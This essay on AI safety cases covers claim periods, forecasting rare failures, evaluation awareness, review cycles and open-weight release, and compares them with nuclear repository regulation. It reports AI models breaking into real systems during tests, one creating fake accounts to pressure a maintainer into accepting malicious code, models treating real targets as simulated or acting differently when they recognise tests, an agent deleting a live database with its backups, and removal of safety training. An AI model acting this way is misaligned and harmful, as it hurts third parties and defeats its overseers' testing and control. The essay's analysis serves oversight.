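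### Learning from near misses

A record of passes and failures leaves out how close the model came to failing. If testers send a model the same forbidden request a thousand times, it may refuse 990 times and answer 10. Someone who sent the request once would probably record a pass.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these near misses to predict failures in a larger deployment. They estimated the probability that each test query would produce the unwanted behaviour. They took the ten queries with the highest probabilities and studied how the probability for the worst query rises as the number of queries grows. If p is the highest probability among n queries, then −log(−log p) follows roughly a straight line when plotted against log n. They fitted this line to a small test and extended it to larger values of n.

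In practice, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks −log p by the same factor. Suppose the factor is one half, and the worst of 10 queries causes a failure once in 100 million attempts. The worst of 100 would cause one once in 10,000 attempts, the worst of 1,000 once in 100, and the worst of 100,000 about once in three. A developer that tried 1,000 queries once each would most likely see no failures, but could tell from the near misses that a much larger deployment was likely to produce some.

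Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

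As a shortcut, most of these tests used the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence or keyword. In a smaller test with complete answers, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases. The researchers also gave a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under thousands of instructions about its role. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the small test had made the model more likely than not to choose the bad answer. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it does when it can act.

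The deployments in the study were at most about a thousand times as large as the tests. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale but didn't check, because generating enough queries would have cost too much. They also suggest using it on live traffic to forecast how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. A developer could use that forecast to set a safety case's claim period and recalculate it every day.

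### Counting uses instead of months

These methods all measure experience in trials, so a claim lasts for less time when a service grows and gets through those trials faster. Bishop and colleagues give the example of a car fleet whose clean record supports a claim covering five times as much driving. If the fleet stays the same size, one clean year supports a claim for five more years. If the maker adds cars at a constant rate, one clean year supports only about 1.45 more. After five clean years at that rate, the claim would last another 7.2 years, or 4.5 if the maker then quadrupled production.

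Use of an AI service may grow exponentially. If its total use to date doubles every d months, and the record supports a claim about k times as much further use, the same reasoning gives a horizon of d × log₂(k + 1) months. With k = 5 and d = 6, that is 15.5 months. Unlike the car fleet's horizon, this one doesn't get longer as the clean record does, because the rate of use grows as fast as the record.

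The biggest jump in use usually comes at release. Suppose a company's staff have completed 10 million clean sessions with a model, which supports a claim about the next 50 million. At the staff's rate of 100,000 sessions a day, the claim would last 500 days. If the public then starts 10 million sessions a day, the claim will last only five days, even if the developer wrote that it was valid for 500.

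A safety case could therefore state a maximum number of uses. It would still need an end date, because attackers learn new techniques even if the number of uses stays the same. The claim would lapse at whichever limit came first.

The developer also has to choose what to count. Littlewood and Strigini note that aircraft control systems are most likely to cause an accident during take-off and landing, so failures per flight may be a better measure than failures per hour. For AI, a five-minute conversation and a job in which an agent works alone for a day shouldn't both count as one session. The number of actions an agent takes, or the number of times it has access to something valuable, would better reflect its exposure.

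A record of past behaviour is less reliable if the search for failures was incomplete. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed some records, and that staff found a fourth case in August. That case dated from January, so for about seven months Anthropic's record had looked cleaner than it was. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. If a search finds only three-quarters of failures, the rule of three's upper bound on the true failure rate rises from 3/n to 4/n.

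### Future use that differs from past use

Every calculation so far assumes that future trials will resemble past ones. Littlewood and Strigini require test cases to be statistically representative of real use, and Jones and colleagues draw their test and deployment queries from the same source. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a summer's driving to predict winter accidents.

A change in the mix of tasks can greatly weaken a claim. Suppose one session in 10,000 gives a model an opportunity to cause serious harm. Ten million sessions without harm then include 1,000 such opportunities, so the model might still cause harm in up to 0.3% of opportunities, or about three times in the next ten million sessions. If the developer then gives the model access to customers' servers and one session in 100 provides an opportunity, the same 0.3% rate would mean 300 harmful sessions in ten million,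 so the old record supports a claim only a hundredth as strong even though the model has not changed.

Attackers cause a different problem because they don't choose requests at random and they share what works. An estimate that one request in a million gets past a safeguard may be correct for ordinary users, but it no longer applies once thousands of people are sending one that works. Jones and colleagues studied only people who don't adapt to the model's answers.

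Past results also can't be assumed to apply after an update. Bishop and colleagues suggest that an old record can still count if the developer shows that the change did not make the system less safe, and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites later work that puts this argument into mathematical form. An AI developer can't assume that a new model is at least as safe as the old one. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on) in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

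Even a small repair can introduce a new fault. Repairs also produce diminishing returns, because the faults that cause errors most often are usually found first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A developer that blocks every successful attack it sees may still be vulnerable to many rarer ones.

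### Models that notice tests

A test that closely resembles real use can still mislead if the model can tell the difference. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, with live internet access and some safety filters turned off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 that used its model Claude Mythos 5. In the worst, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that this caused no real-world harm.

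Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the episode in simulations for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problems were most pronounced in Mythos 5.

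People usually worry that a model will behave well because it recognises a test. Here the model behaved badly towards real targets while reasoning that they were simulated. Both possibilities make test results a poor guide to real use. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model seemed to know that nobody would get hurt. That seems right, since a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones could behave the same way after release.

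Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's simulations but remarked more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The explanation matters for a safety case because better training should still help in real use, whereas good behaviour that depends on noticing a test may disappear.

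If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, only the tests it fails to recognise are evidence about how it will behave in real use. Suppose it passes 1,000 tests but recognised 900 of them. The other 100 support an upper bound of 3% on its failure rate, rather than the 0.3% that 1,000 unrecognised tests would support. Nobody knows how many tests a model has recognised, because it can recognise one without mentioning it. It may also have many clues that it is being tested. In April 2026, AISI put an AI agent in a sealed-off test environment, and the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator despite precautions.

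Developers could get some idea of how much a model's behaviour differs between tests and real use by comparing rates of minor failures, such as claiming to have finished a task when it isn't done. These happen often enough to count in both settings. If a model does this in 1% of tests but 4% of real jobs, its good results on tests for more dangerous behaviour also deserve less trust. Similar rates wouldn't show that those results can be trusted, because a model might behave differently only when the stakes are high.

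### Whether AI has natural analogues

Developers of nuclear waste repositories have evidence that avoids this problem, because minerals behave the same whether or not they are being tested. They look for natural analogues, places where processes like the ones they study have already happened. About two billion years ago, uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon became natural nuclear reactors, and scientists can now study what happened to the waste. Ewing and Grambow (2025), in *Final thoughts*, describe how researchers combined laboratory results with observations from Oklo to assess how spent fuel behaves over billions of years. Others compared waste glass with volcanic glass that formed in the ocean, and confirmed that glass dissolves slowly in confined spaces. In some clay formations, chlorine-36 and other soluble substances have taken many millions of years to move through the rock.

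An analogue also needs to resemble what it stands in for. Ewing and Grambow note that glasses with different compositions behave very differently, so an old piece of glass is good evidence only about similar glass. Geologists also find only the deposits that survived, not those that dissolved long ago. But chemistry worked the same way two billion years ago as it will in a million years, so a good analogue can be used to check the long-range calculations in a performance assessment. Ewing and Grambow think that several barriers and lines of evidence add more confidence than a larger calculated margin.

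AI developers lack past cases that closely match the model they need to make a claim about, even though their records can be longer than the period the claim covers. An AI developer may have a year of records for a model and need to claim only another six months, whereas the developer of a nuclear waste repository has decades of experiments and needs to make a claim about a million years. Last year's model ran for a year without a catastrophe partly because it was less capable, and that reason doesn't apply to its successor. The long record of human employees in positions of trust shows what temptations and controls matter for people, but a model may respond to them differently.

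The best evidence of how a model will behave is probably its own earlier use, with the same weights, tools and kind of customer. Records of older models are more useful as evidence about attackers than about the new model. AISI found that recent models with public weights were about as good at cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. So when a model with a given level of hacking skill becomes available to download, companies that run similar closed models may already have several months of records of how people try to misuse them. The same people may try the same methods on the new model, although its response will depend on its own training.

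## Renewal, withdrawal and releases that cannot be undone

Evidence about an AI model goes out of date quickly, so a developer that claims a model will stay safe for a long time has to keep checking that claim. The US Department of Energy does something similar at WIPP, a repository for nuclear weapons waste in New Mexico, where the safety case covers 10,000 years but must be renewed about every five years. Such reviews are less useful after an operator seals a repository or a developer publishes a model's weights, because it may then be impossible to correct any mistakes found.

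### Renewing a 10,000-year claim every five years

Congress requires DOE to show periodically that the repository still meets EPA's rules. DOE's application updates the description of the site, including its geology, groundwater and climate, and contains a new performance assessment. EPA first checks that the application is complete, in practice by sending questions until it has what it needs. It then considers public comments and does its own technical review, focusing on what has changed since the last application.

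After an accident in 2014 contaminated the south end of the repository, DOE abandoned one section there and gave up plans to seal four others individually. By the 2019 application, it had also added six tonnes of surplus plutonium to the planned waste, so it had to start accounting for the gas that radiation produces in salty water.

But some of the most serious problems EPA found were mistakes or doubtful assumptions, not recent changes at the site. Errors in a chemical database made one group of radioactive elements seem about ten times less soluble than they are. Since its first application in 1996, DOE had also assumed that only half of the dissolved plutonium would be in its more soluble form, but published research increasingly suggested that nearly all of it would be.

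EPA reran DOE's computer models with these and other corrections. At one of the two probability levels it checks, calculated releases rose from 0.069 to 0.167, against a limit of 1. At the other, they rose from 0.75 to 1.77, against a limit of 10. EPA recertified WIPP in 2022, partly because DOE's cautious treatment of the abandoned area had made all the figures too high. It told DOE to correct the 2019 calculation before using it as a baseline again.

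The calculated releases more than doubled but were still only about a sixth of the limits, so EPA could leave the repairs to the next application. An AI developer with a twofold capability margin could not put off the repairs, because an error of the same size would put its model over the danger threshold.

Renewal is only part of the oversight. DOE must report significant changes and any release of radioactive material, and send EPA a list of smaller changes every year. EPA inspects the site, sometimes without warning, and can modify, suspend or revoke the certification. EPA decides on new designs separately from recertification.

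The five-year schedule has slipped. EPA took roughly two years to decide each of the first two renewals and more than three to decide each of the next two. When it decided on the 2019 application, the next was due in less than two years. EPA's *WIPP Certification and Recertification* explains that in 2023 the agency let DOE count the five years from the date EPA declares an application complete. That moved the next deadline from March 2024 to 26 November 2026, more than seven and a half years after the previous application.

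DOE wanted more time for experiments, which is reasonable when the rock hardly changes in a decade. The same rule would be risky for AI. If a developer must renew its safety case six months after each approval, and each review takes four months, ten months pass between applications. The interval should run from the date of the evidence rather than the date of approval.

### Review in other industries

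The British regulations that followed the Piper Alpha explosion made operators of offshore oil and gas installations resubmit their safety cases at least every three years. Since 2005, an accepted case has lasted for the life of the installation. The operator must do its own thorough review of the case at least every five years and send the regulator a summary. It also needs the regulator's acceptance before making a material change.

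British nuclear power stations have a periodic safety review every ten years, which compares the plant with modern standards and looks ahead to the next review. The regulator can also allow a much shorter period when a plant has a particular problem. In August 2019 it let a reactor at Hunterston B in Scotland restart with cracks in its graphite core, but only for about four months of operation. It expressed the limit as an amount of energy produced, because the graphite deteriorates with use. A safety claim about an AI service could also lapse after a certain amount of use.

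*Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*, a talk by Stroud (2026), introduces assurance using the MOT, Britain's annual roadworthiness test for cars. The car in the example passed in April 2026 with a nail in one tyre, which the tester noted as something to monitor. The certificate was valid for a year, although nobody had claimed that the tyre would last that long. Most current AI rules likewise set a date for the next test but no claim period.

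| | How far the claim reaches | Full review | What prompts an earlier review |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIPP | 10,000 years after disposal | Every five years, with delays | Significant change; release of radioactive material |
| UK offshore installation | Life of the installation | At least every five years | Material change; regulator's instruction |
| UK nuclear reactor | Usually until the next review | Every ten years | Findings from inspections and shutdowns |
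| British car | Condition on the day of the test | Every year | None in the certificate; the driver must keep the car roadworthy |

The claims range from one day to 10,000 years, but all the review intervals are between one and ten years. The interval doesn't need to grow in proportion to the length of the claim, because it depends more on how quickly the system, or what people know about it, can change. For a frontier AI model, that means reviews months apart, whether the claim covers three months or three years.

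### The repository that failed its review

Britain's Low Level Waste Repository, near the village of Drigg on the Cumbrian coast, has taken lightly contaminated waste since 1959, first in trenches and later in concrete vaults. Its operator submitted a safety case in 2002, and the Environment Agency rejected it about three years later. Thompson (2016), in *The Importance of Getting it Right*, explains why. Thompson ran the company that later took over the site, and so had some interest in stressing its predecessor's mistakes, but the reasons are those of the regulator:

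- The operator had not shown that it had reduced radiation doses as far as was reasonable, which British rules require even below the limit.
- It had not dealt properly with coastal erosion.
- It had not worked out how much radioactivity the site could safely hold.
- Some of its estimates of dose and risk exceeded the regulator's guidance.

The operator had considered that either a glacier or the sea might destroy the site, but had concentrated on the glacier. The replacement case assumed that the sea would destroy it and dismissed the glacier as not credible. The first case therefore had these faults when the operator submitted it, and a shorter claim period would not have removed them.

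The Environment Agency let the operator continue to dispose of waste in the existing vault, but the operator could only store waste temporarily in a planned new vault and could not put the final cap on the old vault and trenches. In effect, the regulator allowed work to continue while blocking the steps that would be hardest to undo. An AI regulator could respond to a weak safety case in the same way, by letting existing customers keep using a model but forbidding new tools, wider access or publication of the weights until the developer has fixed the argument.

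The new operator submitted a completely different case on the day it was due, 1 May 2011. It had 26 main arguments, each linked to its evidence. A standing group of outside experts had criticised the case while it was being written. The Environment Agency approved it in November 2015. Thompson complains that the review took four and a half years, and suggests that the regulator agree parts of the next case in advance.

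The 2015 permit called for the next update to the safety case by May 2021, but the deadline later became 1 May 2026. Nuclear Waste Services' *LLW Repository 2026 Environmental Safety Case Submission* (2026) describes the updated case, which also considers whether the site could take some more radioactive waste. The company expects the review to last several years. If it takes as long as the last one, the regulator will finish in late 2030, and until then the latest case it has fully judged will be the one written in 2011. Meanwhile, the company maintains a "live" version of the case and checks proposed changes against it.

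Nuclear Waste Services' *Management and Dialogue* (2026) describes four levels of regular meetings with regulators, from senior managers to technical specialists, and discussions of methods throughout the writing of the new case. This contact should prevent another wasted decade, but a regulator that has spent years discussing a case may find it harder to reject. An AI regulator that works this closely with a developer should probably have someone else make the final decision.

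Regulators need partial measures because complete withdrawal can itself do harm. On 4 December 2026, New Mexico moved to revoke WIPP's hazardous waste permit. According to ABC News' *New Mexico says 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at US lab* (2026), the state wants DOE to remove deteriorating drums from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where wildfires threaten them. Its complaint was not about how well WIPP contains waste. WIPP will keep operating while the state drafts a new permit and holds hearings. If the state closed WIPP, the drums would have no other underground repository to go to. Withdrawing a popular AI model could likewise do harm by sending its users to one with weaker safeguards.

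### Safety cases that update as evidence arrives

To catch triggers as they happen, engineers have proposed "dynamic" safety cases, which link each claim to measurements and flag the claim when a measurement leaves its expected range. In the earlier example, where a test score reached 42 against a predicted maximum of 36, a dynamic case would automatically mark the twelve-month claim as unsupported on the day the result came in.

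Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, propose three tools for safety cases. A "builder" updates the case after each round of tests, a "validator" helps a regulator or auditor check it, and a "registry" stores each approved version. They think AI needs such tools because developers discover a model's abilities after training it instead of specifying them beforehand. A company may also build its product on another firm's model, which can change without notice and leave the product's safety case describing a system that no longer exists.

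In *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) found that applications of dynamic safety cases "remain scarce" even though the theory is well developed. They worked on robots that share a workspace with people, for which published standards help to show what to measure, but frontier AI has no comparable standards for most of its serious risks.

A dynamic case also can't flag an assumption that nobody thought to measure. Many such assumptions are about people. *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Post, Woods and IJtsma, 2025) notes that mistaken assumptions about how people and automation work together often lead to breakdowns. For example, a safety case might assume that staff will read every alert. The software can record that it sent 400 alerts in a day, but somebody has to find out whether staff read them.

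Continuous updating also creates a problem for reviewers. The Environment Agency took four and a half years to judge one fixed set of documents. If a case changes every day, the version a regulator approves is never quite the version in force. A reasonable compromise is to let the measurements update automatically but freeze the argument and the acceptable ranges until a reviewer agrees to change them. Otherwise a developer whose model scores 42 could raise the limit from 36 to 45.

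### Arguments that were wrong from the start

Late on 14 February 2014, an air monitor at WIPP detected radioactive material underground. Most of the contaminated air went through filters, but some leaked past them to the surface, and 21 workers tested positive for small amounts of internal contamination. The release was below the official limits. WIPP stopped taking waste for almost three years.

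The U.S. Department of Energy's *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2014) traces the leak to an early assumption that a large underground release would not happen. Regular inspections were supposed to prevent the roof from falling on the waste, so the analysts did not count on the filters to protect anyone. The parts that directed air through the filters therefore did not have to meet the nuclear industry's standard, and they leaked. For the same reason, the air monitors had the lowest safety rating. Only one was working on the night of the leak, and staff switched it off within half an hour because it seemed to be malfunctioning. At 9.15 the next morning, ten hours after the alarm, they learned that radioactive material had got past the filters.

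The safety analysis was current, since DOE's contractor had revised it several times since 2010, but the revisions had made it weaker. In the latest one, the contractor had dropped 15 of 22 accident scenarios without a clear justification. It had removed one of these, a roof fall in a section still receiving waste, by mistake, and DOE's local office had approved the revision without noticing. Frequent review can therefore weaken a safety case if each version omits something and nobody notices. Reviewers should compare every version with the previous one and ask for a reason for each deletion.

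Investigators first suspected a roof fall, but later found that a drum from Los Alamos had burst because its contents reacted with a wheat-based cat litter used as an absorbent. Restoring the missing scenario would not have predicted this, but it might have led DOE to install filters that didn't leak, which would have worked whatever caused the release. This is a reason for AI developers to have some safeguards that don't depend on knowing why a model might misbehave.

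DOE had a separate safety case for the 10,000 years after disposal, and its application to renew that case reached EPA six weeks after the accident. EPA (2017) approved the renewal and stated that the decision was not linked to reopening the site. A long-term claim can therefore remain valid while the operation it depends on has failed. AI has a similar division, because a case for releasing a model provides little evidence about whether the model is safe to test.

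The 2026 incidents happened during testing. Claude models broke into real outside systems after Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation. The tests were supposed to have no internet connection, but a configuration error had given them one. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, because the company had underestimated what it could do. As at WIPP, people lacked the means to notice an event because they had judged that it would not happen.

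These assumptions were false from the start, so an expiry date would not have helped unless it had led someone to check them. A short test before every run to see whether the environment was sealed would have been more useful than a complete review every three months.

OpenAI now requires monitoring for reinforcement learning on models above a certain level of ability. This adds about 20% to the computing cost and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Constantin reports that, besides the two-week training pause in August, OpenAI put its largest run on hold. It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now has no live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment.

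The continual testing addresses the false assumption directly. The monitoring rule is weaker, because OpenAI still has to judge a model's ability before it knows whether the rule applies, and that was the judgement it got wrong. It would be safer to monitor every model until tests show that the model doesn't need monitoring.

The pauses at least show that a company can suspend its work without first proving that its safety case has failed. A company loses much less from an eleven-day pause than from a permanent withdrawal, so a pause should require much less evidence.

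### What an operator gives up by closing a repository

The International Commission on Radiological Protection, in guidance published in 2013, divides the life of a radioactive waste repository into three periods by level of oversight. During direct oversight, staff can still inspect the waste and move it. Indirect oversight begins when they seal the repository. Authorities can then keep records, control the use of the land and take measurements from the surface, but they can no longer easily reach the waste. If people eventually forget that the site exists, there is no oversight, and only the barriers contain the waste.

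Many countries delay the change from direct to indirect oversight. American rules for Yucca Mountain required the Department of Energy to keep the waste retrievable for 50 years after the first delivery. French law requires a deep repository to be reversible for at least 100 years. The Nuclear Energy Agency describes the choice between closing a repository early and keeping it open as partly ethical. Keeping it open gives later generations more freedom to decide, but also makes them responsible for maintaining it.

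Waste can become harder to retrieve even if nobody decides to give up the option, as happens at WIPP when the salt closes in around it. But an operator will normally have decades of observations before it seals a repository, and it can use them in the final safety case.

Many AI developers publish a model's weights on the day they launch it, when they have no record of how the public uses it. A developer could instead offer the model through its own service for six months or a year, study how people try to misuse it, and then decide whether to publish the weights. xAI did something like this with Grok 2, publishing the weights in August 2025, about a year after the model's launch. Researchers and small companies would have to wait longer for the weights of the newest models, but the developer would have much better evidence when making a decision it cannot reverse.

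### Hosted models and published weights

A developer can withdraw a hosted model, which runs only on the developer's computers, but this protects people only if the harm takes longer than the response. Stroud quotes the founder of PocketOS, a software company, who reported that an AI coding agent deleted the company's live database and all the attached backups in one step in April 2026. According to an analysis Stroud also quotes, the agent wrote a confession nine seconds after the deletion. Even OpenAI's new system for stopping a model, which works within 35 seconds of an order, would have been too slow. A hosted model's safety case therefore still needs safeguards against irreversible actions, such as requiring a person to approve them.

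A developer can also lose control of a hosted model if its weights leak. In March 2023, copies of Meta's first LLaMA model appeared online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers, and Meta could not get them all back. Any safety case that relies on withdrawing a model therefore depends on its weights staying secret.

After publication, anyone with suitable computers can run the model, change it and remove its safeguards. *BadLlama* (Gade and colleagues, 2023) describes removing the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. In the Commission's terms, the developer has quickly moved from direct to indirect oversight. It can still warn people about misuse and ask the large download sites to remove copies, but it can't rely on either measure.

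Once a developer releases a model's weights, the safety case must depend on what will stay true of those weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tried to build in such a property by removing text related to biological threats from the training data. Their models resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing knowledge, but they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool.

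Another approach is to test the most dangerous version of a model that someone else could make. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The models were still less capable than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below the company's High threshold. This is much better evidence than a test of the original models with their refusals in place. But it only measured what people could do with the methods of August 2025, and the weights will be available for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

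People who favour publishing weights argue that it lets independent researchers study a model in ways a hosted service doesn't allow, keeps a few companies from controlling the technology, and gives defenders the same tools as attackers. Although publishing makes the developer's own safety claim harder to support over time, it can make its customers' claims easier to support. Lee and colleagues worry about products built on a model that its supplier changes without notice, but a hospital that downloads a model can keep the exact version it tested for as long as it likes.

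Critics reply that a mistaken release is permanent, that attackers can work in private and need only one success, and that defenders often need time to use a new tool. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reviewed the arguments in July 2024 and found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at the time. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. Models have become much more capable since then, so its conclusion is now more dated than its method, which was to judge how much risk open weights add beyond what people could already do with hosted models and other technology.

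### How far a claim about open weights must reach

The shortest defensible claim for an open model would last until equally capable open models are common, because after that one more adds little risk. Open models seem to catch up with closed ones quickly. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones, and in October 2025 it put the average gap at around three months. In cybersecurity, AISI found a gap of four to seven months. If METR's 3.6-month doubling time for task length applies to both kinds of model, that gap means closed models can do tasks about two to four times as long.

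On this view, a company that publishes a model as good as the best closed ones may only need to show that the model is safe for about half a year. The argument is sound if comparable weights are already available to download. It is much weaker if they are only expected to be, because it then treats the next company's release as inevitable. If every company reasons this way about the next, each can publish a dangerous model without accepting responsibility for it. An early release may also lead to later ones sooner by giving competitors a model to build on.

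Alternatively, the claim could last until defences against the danger are in place. In the earlier example, the released model's fourfold margin lasts two years. That is long enough if the danger is an attack on known software weaknesses and the organisations at risk can repair them within a year. If the danger is a biological attack, and governments need three years to build up vaccine production and disease surveillance, the margin runs out a year too soon. The developer would have to name the defences, say who is building them and give evidence for when they will be ready.

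Because a developer can never withdraw released weights, the strictest requirement would be a claim with no time limit. Nobody could support such a claim for a capable model by predicting what people will be able to do with it using future tools. If regulators required one, developers could probably publish only models that add nothing to what is already freely available. That may be the right rule for the most serious dangers, but applying it to every risk would also block many useful models whose worst failures people could repair.

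A claim could instead last until the time of greatest harm, as several repository regulators required. The total danger from a published model may never peak, but the danger it adds to what people could do without it probably does. That peak would come after better tools have made the model dangerous and before defences or equally capable alternatives have made it unimportant. This is an inference from the repository rules, and nobody appears to have tested it. It suggests that a claim about open weights should last until the named defences are working. A developer should be able to end the claim earlier only by pointing to comparable weights that are already public, not by predicting that somebody else will publish them.
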